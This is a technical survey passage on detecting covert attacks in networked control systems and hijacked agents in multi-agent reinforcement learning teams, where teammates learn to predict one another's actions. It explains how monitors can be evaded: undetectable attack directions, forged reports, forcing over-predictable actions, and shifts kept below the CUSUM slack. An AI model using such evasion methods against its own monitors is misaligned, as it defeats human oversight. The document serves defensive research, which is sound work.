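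Barboni, Rezaee and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of covert cyber-attacks in interconnected systems*, built a detection method on this discrepancy and tested it on a simulated power network. Barboni and Parisini (2020), in *Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems*, give the equations without noise. The states are now vectors. Let x̃ᵢ be the drift of victim i, eᵢ the estimation error that the victim's unit can compute, and Aⱼᵢ the matrix that describes how the victim's state affects neighbour j. If no other site is under attack and the other estimates have settled, the errors at the victim and the neighbour follow

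eᵢ(k+1) = Fᵢeᵢ(k),

eⱼ(k+1) = Fⱼeⱼ(k) + Aⱼᵢ(eᵢ(k) + x̃ᵢ(k)).

The engineers choose the estimators so that Fᵢ and Fⱼ make old errors decay. The victim's error then goes to zero, but Aⱼᵢx̃ᵢ(k), the general form of 0.1d(k), keeps being added to the neighbour's error.

Each control unit runs two estimators. A stand-alone estimator works out the unit's own state while treating the neighbours' influence as unknown, and the unit sends this estimate to its neighbours. A coupled estimator also uses the estimates received from neighbours, and the unit uses its residual to decide whether to raise an alarm. If the units sent out the coupled estimates instead, false data from one site would affect its neighbours' estimates, and alarms could spread to sites far from the attack. The stand-alone estimator needs enough sensors to separate the neighbours' influence from the plant's own behaviour.

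### When the effect exceeds the noise

Real plants and sensors are noisy, so the neighbour's residual is never exactly zero. Benciolini (2020), in *Model-based Distributed Strategies for Detection and Isolation of Covert Cyber-Attacks*, a master's thesis that Parisini supervised, derives an alarm threshold for noise with known limits. The threshold r̄ is an upper bound on the residual that noise alone can produce, so noise never causes a false alarm. Detection is certain once the attack's contribution to the neighbour's residual exceeds 2r̄, because noise can cancel at most r̄ of that contribution. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, noise could reduce a contribution of 0.35 to 0.15 and prevent the alarm, but it could not reduce a contribution of 0.45 below 0.25.

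Suppose the neighbour in the example predicts its state one step ahead from its latest reading, so the unexplained influence adds directly to the residual. With a threshold of 0.2, detection is certain once 0.1d(k) exceeds 0.4, which happens at step 8. Detection may come sooner if the noise has the same sign as the attack's influence.

With a threshold of 0.3, the contribution would have to exceed 0.6 to guarantee an alarm, but it never exceeds 0.5. The neighbour would probably still raise an alarm, because noise is rarely at its limit. The guarantee covers only drifts larger than 2r̄ divided by the coupling strength. At a threshold of 0.3, that means drifts above 6 with a coupling of 0.1, and above 60 with a coupling of 0.01. Detectors based on physical coupling are therefore of little use at sites that barely influence one another.

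### Finding and correcting the victim

A neighbour's alarm shows that something is wrong nearby, but it may not identify which site is under attack, because the neighbour may be connected to several. In Barboni and colleagues' method, each unit therefore sends its alarm to all its neighbours, and a unit concludes that its own plant is under attack if all its neighbours have raised alarms.

Al-Dabbagh, Barboni and Parisini, in *Distributed Detection and Isolation of Covert Cyber Attacks*, applied this approach to a simulation of six pendulums joined by springs. The adversary made pendulum 3 swing along a path of its own for ten seconds while the reported angle looked normal. Pendulum 3 is connected to pendulums 1, 4 and 5, so those three should raise alarms. Working through the connections gives the following:

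| Pendulum | Connected to | Neighbours that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 6 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 3, 6 | 0 of 2 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 5 | 2 of 3 |

The rule identifies only pendulum 3 as a victim. Without the spring between pendulums 2 and 6, all the remaining neighbours of both would raise alarms, and the rule would wrongly identify these two healthy pendulums as victims too. Benciolini proves that, with one attack per neighbourhood, this error occurs exactly when all of a healthy site's neighbours are also neighbours of the victim.

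Al-Dabbagh and colleagues' remedy is to add an estimator for each neighbour. Each estimator uses that neighbour's report and treats the influence of all the others as unknown, so only the one that relies on the victim's report gives a wrong estimate. This requires more from the sensors than the basic method does. *Diagnosis of stealthy local cyber-attacks in large-scale systems* (Barboni, 2021) extends the basic method to identify the victim in every network layout, but requires more communication.

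The neighbours can also measure the drift. In the scalar example, dividing the unexplained influence of 0.5 by the coupling of 0.1 gives a drift of 5, which the victim's controller can then correct. Barboni and Parisini do the same for vectors by fitting one drift to the evidence from all neighbours. If the adversary's added signal is constant, the correction eventually becomes exact. A full estimate is possible only if the couplings to the neighbours together reveal every component of the victim's state. Their analysis also leaves out noise.

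### Where neighbours fail too

A neighbour can detect only a drift that affects it. If the coupling is zero, the neighbour's residual shows no more sign of the attack than the victim's does. Even with nonzero coupling, a drift has no effect on the neighbour if it lies in the null space of Aⱼᵢ. For example, if the neighbour responds only to the sum of two components of the victim's state, the adversary can raise one and lower the other by the same amount without affecting the neighbour.

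The neighbour's own readings must also be genuine. An adversary who controls the sensors at both sites can calculate how the victim's drift moves the neighbour and subtract that movement from the neighbour's readings too. Al-Dabbagh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the victim's neighbours are not under attack.

The reports between sites are just as critical, and Benciolini and Al-Dabbagh and colleagues both assume that the adversary cannot change them. In the example, the neighbour detects the attack because the victim's unit passes on an unaltered but mistaken estimate of 10. An adversary who controls that message could send the true value, which is 15 in the long run. The neighbour would then expect an influence of 1.5, receive 1.5 and find nothing wrong. To detect the attack, it would have to know that the victim should not be at 15. The same is true when the adversary controls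 the whole agent.

Adding checks between neighbours does not always help. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) considers several estimators that track the same system and compare results with their neighbours. An attack can still make an estimate's error grow without limit if the system is unstable and the error stays in a part of the state that the estimator's sensors do not measure.

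### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Some attacks would be undetectable even to a central monitor that received every reading from every site. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012; journal version 2013) defines an attack as undetectable if the plant could have produced exactly the same readings without it, perhaps from a different starting state. Covert attacks are a special case. The analysis assumes the adversary knows the plant's equations and its full state at all times.

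For an ordinary linear plant, an adversary has an undetectable attack if and only if there are a number s, a nonzero state x and an attack signal g such that

(sI − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0.

The matrix A describes the plant's dynamics, and C describes what the sensors read. B and D describe where the adversary can add signals to the plant and to the readings, respectively. The first equation means the adversary can move the plant in direction x, and the movement grows by a factor of s at each step. The second means the readings show none of this movement.

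Such an attack is possible if the example has a second victim with the same equation and the same coupling of 0.1 to the neighbour. The adversary adds 1 to one victim's commands and subtracts 1 from the other's, then removes the resulting drifts of +5 and −5 from their readings. The drifts' effects on the neighbour, +0.5 and −0.5, cancel. Both equations hold with s = 1, and all three sites report normal operation while two of them are far from where they should be.

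If the adversary can't falsify any readings, D is zero and the second equation becomes Cx = 0. The adversary can then hide only movements that no sensor measures. An attack on actions alone is therefore much harder to conceal from a monitor that knows the plant's dynamics. A monitor that only checks whether the readings at one moment fit together can't detect any attack on the dynamics, because even a badly disturbed plant produces consistent readings.

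Identifying which signals the adversary has attacked is harder than detecting the attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some attack on k signals is unidentifiable exactly when some attack on at most 2k signals is undetectable. For example, if the smallest undetectable attack requires four signals, a monitor can detect every attack on two signals but cannot always identify which two.

An operator might add a secret test signal to the commands to expose the adversary. This works against an adversary who replays old recordings, but not against a covert attack, because the plant's response to the test signal adds to its other responses and appears in the readings as usual.

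Secretly changing the scale of a signal is more promising. Suppose the sensor in the example doubles each reading and the receiver halves it again. An adversary who doesn't know this subtracts d from 2x, so the receiver gets x − d/2. With the command at 2, half of the drift becomes visible. The sensor must scale the reading before the adversary can alter it, and an eavesdropper could learn a fixed scaling factor. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proposes a scheme that, under certain conditions, prevents covert attacks even if the adversary knows its parameters.

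### Why the methods do not carry over directly to learned teams

To model normal operation, the neighbours' detectors use the equations of their own plant, the strength of each coupling and the limits of the noise. A team of learned agents has nothing equivalent. How one predator in Tag affects another depends on where all of them are and how their neural networks respond, so no fixed matrix can describe it. The agents' designers may have a simulator of the environment, but it only predicts what follows from an action, not which action a healthy teammate would have chosen.

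*Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2025) estimates the worst damage a stealthy attack can do when part of a system is poorly modelled. Engineers can use this estimate to assess risk, but not to detect an attack. The estimate also assumes that the system is stable when nobody attacks it.

Learned agents also generally don't send each other estimates of their states. In Barboni and colleagues' scheme, neighbours detect an attack by comparing such an estimate with a physical effect, and a predator that receives no estimates cannot make that comparison. It may, however, be able to see what its teammates do. To judge whether a teammate's action is normal, it must learn to predict that action from past episodes. It must also learn its alarm threshold from data. Without known limits on how far healthy teammates deviate from the prediction,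 the proof that noise never triggers a false alarm no longer applies, and the false alarm rate has to be measured.

The adversary also loses some certainty. It can no longer work out the effect of its own input separately and subtract it, so it again needs a simulation that includes the teammates' responses.

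## Predicting a teammate's actions

Two predators chasing the same prey see much the same thing, so each can learn to predict what the other will do. If a teammate usually acts as predicted when healthy but not when hijacked, wrong predictions are evidence of an attack. How fast this evidence builds up depends on how much the observer's view reveals about what the victim sees.

### Two views of one coin

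Suppose a fair coin is tossed at every step, and two agents each see a noisy copy of the result. One agent, the victim, normally reports its copy. Under attack, it instead reports the result of tossing an unrelated fair coin.

The victim's reports are a random sequence of heads and tails in both cases, so a detector that reads only the reports cannot tell the two cases apart. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes such a detector for single agents, which checks how often each action follows each other action. In the Atari game Freeway, it caught every attack without a false alarm in 12 of 15 set-ups, because those attacks, unlike the coin attack, changed the usual pattern of actions.

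The victim's observations don't change either, because its reports have no effect on the coin. The total variation distance for a detector that reads only those observations is therefore zero.

The observer can do better by predicting that each report will match its own copy. Suppose this prediction is right 90% of the time in normal operation. Under attack it is right only half the time. Each report then changes the odds that an attack is under way:

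- A match has a probability of 0.5 under attack and 0.9 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.
- A mismatch has a probability of 0.5 under attack and 0.1 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Three mismatches in a row take the odds from even to 125 to 1. A match subtracts 0.59 from the natural logarithm of the odds, and a mismatch adds 1.61. Under attack the two are equally likely, so the average gain is ½(−0.59 + 1.61) = 0.51 nats per step. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.) Going from even odds to 100 to 1 requires ln 100 = 4.61 nats, or about 9 steps. The true average number of steps is slightly higher because the last step usually overshoots the target.

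For a prediction that is right with probability q, the average gain is

D = ½ ln(0.5/q) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − q)) = −½ ln(4q(1 − q)).

| Observer's accuracy | Accuracy of each agent's copy | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps to odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 1.61 | 3 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 0.51 | 9 |
| 75% | 85.4% | 0.14 | 32 |
| 60% | 72.4% | 0.020 | 226 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Never |

The second column assumes that both copies are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. Two agents who each see the coin correctly 72% of the time agree only 60% of the time, and at that rate the observer needs as many steps as nine hunts of Tag take.

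The correlation between the observer's copy and the victim's normal report is ρ = 2q − 1, so the formula becomes D = −½ ln(1 − ρ²). For weak correlations, D is close to ρ²/2, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the time to detection. At zero correlation, the observer never detects the attack.

These times assume the observer starts from even odds. If only one episode in a thousand is attacked, the observer needs another 6.9 nats of evidence to reach the same confidence. That takes about 14 more steps at 90% accuracy and about 338 more at 60%.

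The product of the factors is called the likelihood ratio. In normal operation, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the observer watches. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* uses the same principle to test whether players in a repeated game have departed from an equilibrium, but its test is based on their payoffs, not on predicted actions.

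An attack may also begin after a long normal period. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies this for games in which a mediator, such as a route-planning service, recommends an action to each player. It relies on an older theorem about independent observations. If the detector may raise at most one false alarm every γ steps on average, the shortest possible average delay approaches ln γ / D as γ grows. For one false alarm in 10,000 steps, this gives a delay of about 18 steps at 90% accuracy and 451 at 60%.

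### Where the evidence lies

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and normal distributions, also called relative entropy. The average is over attacked data here, whereas the definition of illusory attacks averages over normal data. Let o be what the observer sees and a the victim's action, with P₀ for normal operation and P₁ for an attack. The chain rule for relative entropy splits the total evidence in two:

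D(P₁(o, a) ‖ P₀(o, a)) = D(P₁(o) ‖ P₀(o)) + D(P₁(a | o) ‖ P₀(a | o)).

The last term is an average over what the observer sees under attack. In the coin example, the first term is zero because the observer's copy is the same in both cases, and the second is 0.51 nats. The rule also works with the actions first. The actions alone then contribute zero and the observer's copy given the action contributes 0.51 nats, so in either order all the evidence comes from comparing the action with the observer's copy.

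None of these terms can be negative, so a second view never reduces the available evidence. It adds nothing if it is unrelated to what the victim does. By the same rule, the evidence from an episode is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it. Coin tosses are independent, so 25 of them give 25 × 0.51, or about 12.8 nats. In a real game the contribution varies from step to step.

In most real teams the first term is positive too, because the victim's bad actions change what its teammates see. But this part of the evidence does not identify the victim. A peer detector uses only the second term, which concerns the actions of one particular teammate.

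### Attacks on observations and attacks on actions

The adversary could produce the random reports in two ways. It could show the victim an unrelated coin, which the victim then reports faithfully, or it could let the victim see its proper copy and replace the report. The evidence per step in each case is as follows:

| Data the detector uses | Observation attack | Action control |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's observations | 0 | 0 |
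| The victim's actions | 0 | 0 |
| The victim's observations and its actions | 0 | Unlimited |
| The observer's own copy | 0 | 0 |
| The observer's copy and the victim's actions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

"Unlimited" means that a single mismatch proves the attack, since a healthy victim always reports what it observes. If the victim had a trustworthy detector that compared its actions with its observations, it would therefore catch action control in about two steps, faster than any observer. But it would never catch the observation attack, because its reports would still match what it observes.

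The observer detects both attacks equally fast, without having to distinguish them, because in each case the victim's reports are no longer related to the coin that the observer sees. This is why the 2023 paper can describe every attack as a change in the victim's actions. However, an alarm doesn't show operators whether to replace a sensor, an actuator or the whole agent. A broken sensor could produce the same alarm with no adversary involved.

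### The 2023 detector

In a real team nobody knows the probabilities that the coin example takes for granted. The detector in the 2023 paper by Kazari and colleagues learns the normal ones from data:

1. Train the team as usual and fix its policies.
2. Run the team without an adversary. For each observer i and teammate j, train a network to predict j's action from i's own history of observations and actions.
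3. After deployment, use the network at every step to calculate the probability of each action that j could take.
4. Look at the action j actually takes and score how well it fits the prediction.
5. Average the recent scores and raise an alarm about j if the average falls below a threshold.

The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a list of numbers as a memory and updates it with each new observation. The list has 64 entries in one of the StarCraft scenarios and 128 in the other games. A final layer converts the output into a probability for each action the teammate could take. The network is trained as a classifier, with the observer's history as the input and the teammate's action as the correct label. Training requires no examples of attacks and no access to the victim's observations.

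The observer must know what its teammate did, but it can infer the action if it doesn't observe it directly. Kazari and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone that sees another drone's position and works out how it moved. They assume that every agent has at least one teammate that can follow its actions in this way.

The lecture slides *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) list two obstacles to computing the likelihood ratio as in the coin example, even when the normal probabilities are known. The probability of an action under attack depends on the attack, which the observer doesn't know, and both the normal and the attack probabilities change with the state. Because the probabilities change, standard tests such as Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares data with one fixed distribution, are also ruled out.

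The 2023 detector therefore compares the probability of the action taken with that of the most likely action. If p is the predicted distribution and a the action, the score for one step is

z = log(p(a) / max p).

The normality score c is the average of z over the last w steps, or over all steps so far if there have been fewer than w. The highest possible score is 0, when the teammate takes the most likely action every time. Two invented predictions show what the division by max p does:

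| Action | Confident prediction | Score | Unsure prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Right | 0.20 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Up | 0.08 | −2.17 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Down | 0.02 | −3.56 | 0.20 | −0.41 |

When the network is unsure, no action lowers the score much. Without the division, even the most likely action would score log 0.30 = −1.20 under the unsure prediction, compared with −0.36 under the confident one. A healthy teammate would then look suspicious whenever its actions were hard to predict.

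The correction is only partial, because the normal score still depends on the situation. If the predictions are accurate, a healthy teammate averages −0.50 under the confident prediction and −0.17 under the uncertain one. A fixed threshold therefore has to allow for the lowest normal score.

Each agent needs a predictor for every teammate, so a team of N agents needs N(N − 1) predictors: 6 for the three predators in Tag, 90 for a team of ten and 20,592 for a team of 144. The 2025 paper reduces the number to N by training one predictor for each potential victim and sharing it among all the observers. Sharing made little difference to detection in its experiments, but it requires the agents' observations to have the same format and be roughly symmetric.

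### The coin example again

At 90% accuracy, a match scores 0 and a mismatch scores ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. The average score is 0.1 × (−2.20) = −0.22 in normal operation and 0.5 × (−2.20) = −1.10 under attack. At 60% accuracy, the averages are −0.16 and −0.20, which are hard to tell apart in a short episode.

In this example, the score works as well as the likelihood ratio because both depend only on the number of mismatches. This holds because the adversary picks each report with equal probability and the observer is equally confident at every step. When either condition fails, the score can rank episodes differently from the likelihood ratio and lose some of the evidence.

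The length of the window matters because a short average is noisy. The next table gives the number of mismatches needed to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% in any one full window:

| Window | Mismatches needed | Average score at that number | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 3 | −1.32 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 10 steps | 5 | −1.10 | 0.2% | 62% |
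| 20 steps | 7 | −0.77 | 0.2% | 94% |

With a longer window, the threshold can be closer to the normal average of −0.22 without causing more false alarms.

A long window does not help at the start of an episode. The score after one step is the score of that step alone, and in the coin example it is −2.20 in 10% of normal episodes. No score can be lower, so any threshold that permits an alarm gives a false positive rate of at least 10% per episode. Waiting a few steps before allowing alarms would solve this.

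Long windows also dilute the effect of an attack that begins late. Suppose the threshold is −0.7 and the detector averages over the whole episode. The expected average falls to the threshold after about 24 attacked steps if the attack follows 20 normal steps, but only after about 120 if it follows 100.

### Results in four games

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four scenarios. The first was 2s3z, the StarCraft battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots that Lin and colleagues had attacked. The second was MMM, a StarCraft battle fought by a team of seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, an aircraft that heals the others. The third was Tag, here in a version with five possible actions. In the fourth, Level-Based Foraging, five agents collect four food items on an 8-by-8 grid.

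For each scenario they chose one agent as the victim and trained the predictors on 20,000 normal episodes. They then tested each attack in 400 episodes and counted it as detected as soon as any other agent raised an alarm. The action attack used reinforcement learning to find the actions that reduce the team's reward most. The observation attack was Lin and colleagues' two-step method. Neither adversary took the detector into account. The scores averaged over the whole episode, and the AUC came out as follows:

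| Scenario | Agents on the team | Action attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

The StarCraft scores are close to perfect, but these attacks were easy to spot. In Lin and colleagues' games, the victim deserted its team and hid, which a teammate could notice without a sensitive detector. Also, 400 episodes are too few to establish a very low error rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in 400 normal episodes, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

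In both StarCraft scenarios the scores for the two attacks differed by only 0.001, but in Tag and Level-Based Foraging the observation attack was harder to detect than the action attack. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues' adversary favours actions that the victim's network rates fairly highly, and these look less anomalous to a teammate.

Level-Based Foraging had the lowest score, 0.873. The paper suggests that detection can be difficult there because the agents' observations may be largely unrelated, as in the lower rows of the coin table, or because the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in the victim's behaviour does great harm. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The detector still reached 0.979 against the action attack, so a high AUC against a careless adversary does not show that the observers can predict their teammates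 well. An adversary with knowledge of the detector exploited this weakness.

In MMM, where episodes last up to 150 steps, both attacks triggered an alarm in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. When the attack began at a random moment in the first half of the episode, the average was around 20 steps or less.

Episodes in Tag are much shorter than in StarCraft, and detection took a larger share of them. Kazari and colleagues attribute this to the network's predictions. StarCraft units have more than ten possible actions, and the network gives some of them a very low probability, so choosing one of these can lower the score sharply. The predators in Tag have five actions, and the network gives them almost equal probabilities in the first few steps. The score then stays near zero whatever the victim does, as with the uncertain prediction above.

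This also explains why starting the attack later barely changed the ROC curve in Tag but changed it considerably in MMM. The first steps in Tag provide almost no evidence with or without an attack, so the adversary gains little by skipping them. In MMM, the normal steps before the attack raise the average and delay the alarm, as in the coin example.

The paper also varied the window in MMM while holding the false positive rate at 1%. Short windows slowed detection because they required a lower threshold.

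The experiments monitored one known suspect per scenario, but a deployed team has to monitor every member. If the false positive rate is 1% for each of ten suspects and the errors are independent, about 9.6% of normal episodes will contain a false alarm. The paper also counts false alarms only in unattacked episodes. During an attack, healthy agents have to respond to situations that never came up in training, so their actions may fit the predictions badly too. The paper doesn't measure how often the observers would flag a healthy teammate in such cases, and it doesn't compare the detector with any other.

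Dán's slides contain one result on how much detection helps the team. Under attack, an undefended team won none of its games, and a team that detected the attack and responded to it won 36%. The best of three other defences won 35%, and an "oracle" won 75%. The oracle presumably knows from the start which agent is the victim. If so, late or wrong alarms may explain many of the games the detecting team failed to win. The slides give no details of the game or the attack.

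### A victim that is too predictable

The 2023 detector raises an alarm only when the score is too low. If the adversary always makes the victim take the action the observer considers most likely, every step gets the highest possible score, 0.

An adversary can do harm while keeping the score high when the victim sees something the observer doesn't. Suppose a robot turns left 80% of the time, and in the other 20% it sees an obstacle on the left and turns right. The teammate's network has learned these frequencies but receives no information about when the obstacle is there. When the robot acts normally, its average score is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.28. An adversary who makes the robot turn left every time raises the average to 0 and drives the robot into every obstacle.

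The observer has enough evidence to detect the attack. A healthy robot has only about a 0.9% chance of turning left 21 times in a row. Each left turn adds ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats of evidence, so the odds reach 100 to 1 after 21 steps. The one-sided threshold does not use this evidence. A two-sided test, such as the one in the 2025 paper, also raises an alarm when the score is too high. The 2023 experiments did not include this kind of attack.

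A deliberately random policy has the same weakness. A guard may choose randomly between two routes so that intruders cannot predict the patrol. If an adversary makes the guard always take the more likely route, intruders can predict it, even though each patrol looks normal.

### An earlier detector with a central view

*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that also predicts agents' actions, but has access to the states and actions of the whole team. It uses long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, another kind of recurrent network, in two stages. The first network classifies recent data as normal or anomalous, and a person checks anything it flags. The remaining data go to a second set of networks, one per agent, which predict the probability of each action. The detector flags an action if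 its predicted probability is below 0.10 in games with five actions, or below 0.05 in StarCraft, which has nine.

They tested it on one StarCraft battle with three Marines and two simpler games. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to reach three separate landmarks. In physical deception, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is their target. The adversary controlled one agent's actions for between 25% and 100% of the episode. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. These are the results when the adversary had full knowledge of the agents' networks:

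| Game | Precision, attack 25% of the time | Recall, attack 25% of the time | Precision, attack 100% of the time | Recall, attack 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 37% | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| Physical deception | 28% | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| StarCraft | 39% | 91% | 90% | 98.5% |

The detector had higher recall than the five other classifiers in the study, which included support vector machines and random forests. But when the adversary attacked only a quarter of the time, between 61% and 72% of the alarms were false. Lischke and colleagues attribute the low precision to training on an even mix of normal and attacked data and testing on a different mix. They consider missed attacks more serious than false alarms, though the two would be equally serious for a team that evicts a member after every alarm.

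The numbers aren't comparable with the 2023 detector's AUC scores, which are calculated over whole episodes. The first stage also needs examples of attacks for training, so it may miss an attack unlike those examples. The second stage doesn't have this problem, but it applies a fixed cut-off to each action separately. If a healthy agent takes some action 8% of the time, exactly as the network predicts, it triggers a false alarm every time it takes that action. The 2023 detector averages such actions with the more common ones around them, so an occasional rare action doesn't necessarily trigger an alarm.

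## Continuous actions and fast detection

The 2023 detector needs a probability for every action a teammate could take. In Multiwalker, where a robot sets the force on four joints at every step, using the detector would require dividing each force's range into bins and treating every combination of bins as a separate action.

### Why bins fail

With q bins per dimension and d dimensions there are qᵈ combinations, as Dán notes in his slides. In 2025, Kazari and colleagues proposed predicting a multivariate Gaussian instead, which takes d numbers for the mean and d(d + 1)/2 for the covariance matrix. The network then needs far fewer outputs in the games with several action dimensions:

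| Game | Action dimensions | Outputs with 3 bins | Outputs with 10 bins | Outputs for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Multiwalker | 4 | 81 | 10,000 | 14 |
| Tag | 5 | 243 | 100,000 | 20 |
| World Comm | 9 | 19,683 | 1 billion | 54 |

World Comm is a chase game in which four agents hunt a fifth, and agents can hide in forests. One of the hunters is a leader that always sees everyone and coordinates the team, so its action has nine dimensions rather than the other hunters' five.

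With three bins for a force between −1 and 1, a push of 0.35 and a push of 1 fall into the same bin, so an adversary could nearly triple the force without changing the score. With finer bins, the training data soon becomes too sparse. Kazari and colleagues trained their World Comm predictors on 20,000 episodes of 25 steps, or 500,000 actions, which gives about 25 actions per combination of bins with three bins, but only one action for every 2,000 combinations with ten.

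Predicting each dimension separately would need only qd outputs, or 27 for World Comm with three bins. But it would discard any relation between the dimensions, which usually vary together in a coordinated movement.

### Learning the mean and the covariance

In the 2025 detector, a recurrent network takes the observer's history and outputs a mean μ, which is the best guess of the teammate's next action, and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix describes how far the action is likely to fall from μ in each dimension and how deviations in different dimensions are related.

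A covariance matrix must be symmetric and have positive variance in every direction, and arbitrary network outputs would not meet these conditions. The network therefore outputs a lower triangular matrix L, and the detector computes Σ = LLᵀ, which is a valid covariance matrix as long as no diagonal entry of L is zero.

Training maximises the likelihood of the actions that healthy teammates actually took. For an action a, let y = L⁻¹(a − μ), the deviation from the guess measured in units of the predicted spread. Up to constants, training minimises the average of

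2 Σₖ log Lₖₖ + Σₖ yₖ².

The first term penalises a large predicted spread, and the second penalises an error that is large relative to that spread. If the prediction in a single dimension is typically off by 0.1, a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 gives a loss of −4.61 + 1 = −3.61. A standard deviation of 1 gives about 0, and one of 0.01 gives about 91. The loss is lowest when the predicted spread matches the actual errors.

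The full covariance matrix matters when dimensions are correlated. Suppose a robot has two wheels whose speeds each deviate from the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, so they usually run fast or slow together. An adversary makes one wheel run 1 unit fast and the other 1 unit slow, which turns the robot. A model with independent dimensions gives this action Σₖ yₖ² = 2, the normal average for two dimensions, while a model with the full covariance matrix gives 40.

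### A score with a fixed normal average

The score has the same form as in 2023, with probability densities in place of probabilities: z is the logarithm of the density at the action taken, divided by the highest density anywhere. A Gaussian is highest at its mean, so the score simplifies to

z = −½(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) = −½ Σₖ yₖ².

This is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the predicted and the actual action. Kazari and colleagues prove, using matrix traces, that its normal mean is −d/2 and its normal variance d/2. A shorter route to the same result is:

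1. If the action follows the predicted Gaussian, the d components of y are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The square of such a variable has mean 1 and variance 2.
3. The sum of d independent squares therefore has mean d and variance 2d.
4. Multiplying by −½ gives a mean of −d/2 and a variance of ¼ × 2d = d/2.

Neither number depends on μ or Σ, so a healthy teammate's average score stays the same however confident the prediction is, unlike in the 2023 detector. A healthy robot in Multiwalker averages −2 whether its next movement is easy or hard to predict. Detecting an attack then means detecting a shift in the mean of a stream of numbers, and statisticians have had good methods for that since the 1950s.

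### How CUSUM works

One of the earliest such methods, the Shewhart chart, compares each new measurement with a limit and ignores the earlier ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, explain how CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, recovers the information this throws away. CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratios ℓ of the measurements and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

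W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(n)).

Before a change, ℓ is negative on average, so the sum stays near zero. After the change, ℓ is positive on average, so the sum grows until it crosses the threshold.

In the coin example at 90% accuracy, ℓ averages −0.37 per step in normal operation and +0.51 under attack. With a threshold of 4.61, CUSUM raises the alarm after about 9 attacked steps, whether the attack begins immediately or after 100 normal steps. In the second case, averaging over the whole episode took about 120 steps because it included the normal steps before the attack, which CUSUM's reset discards.

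Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a simulated stream whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 samples, while its standard deviation stays at 1. The shift is too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 samples. A threshold of 1 would detect a change sooner, but in the same run it produced a false alarm at sample 112.

Because an observer can't calculate the likelihood ratio for an unknown attack, Kazari and colleagues use the standardised score u = (z + d/2)/√(d/2), which normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep two sums for each teammate:

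c⁻(t) = max(0, c⁻(t−1) − u(t) − w)

c⁺(t) = max(0, c⁺(t−1) + u(t) − w)

The first sum grows when the actions fit the prediction badly, and the second grows when they fit it too well. The observer subtracts a small slack w at every step to keep both sums near zero in normal operation, and raises an alarm when either sum crosses its threshold.

Take four dimensions, a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8. The normal score has mean −2 and standard deviation √2 = 1.41. An adversary now shifts the actions by three standard deviations in one dimension. The average of yₖ² in that dimension rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10, so the average score falls to −½(3 + 10) = −6.5. That is 4.5 below normal, or 3.18 standard deviations. After subtracting the slack, c⁻ grows by about 2.68 per step and reaches 8 at about step 3. Other shifts give the following:

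| Shift in one dimension (standard deviations) | Average score | Average change in c⁻ per step, before resets | Steps to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.15 | No steady rise |
| 2 | −4 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 3 | −6.5 | 2.68 | 3 |
| 4 | −10 | 5.16 | 2 |

The scores vary a good deal around these averages, and the last step usually overshoots the threshold, so the true average for a three-unit shift is closer to 4 steps. The first row shows the drawback of the slack, since an adversary who keeps the shift below about 1.2 standard deviations adds less to the score per step than the slack removes.

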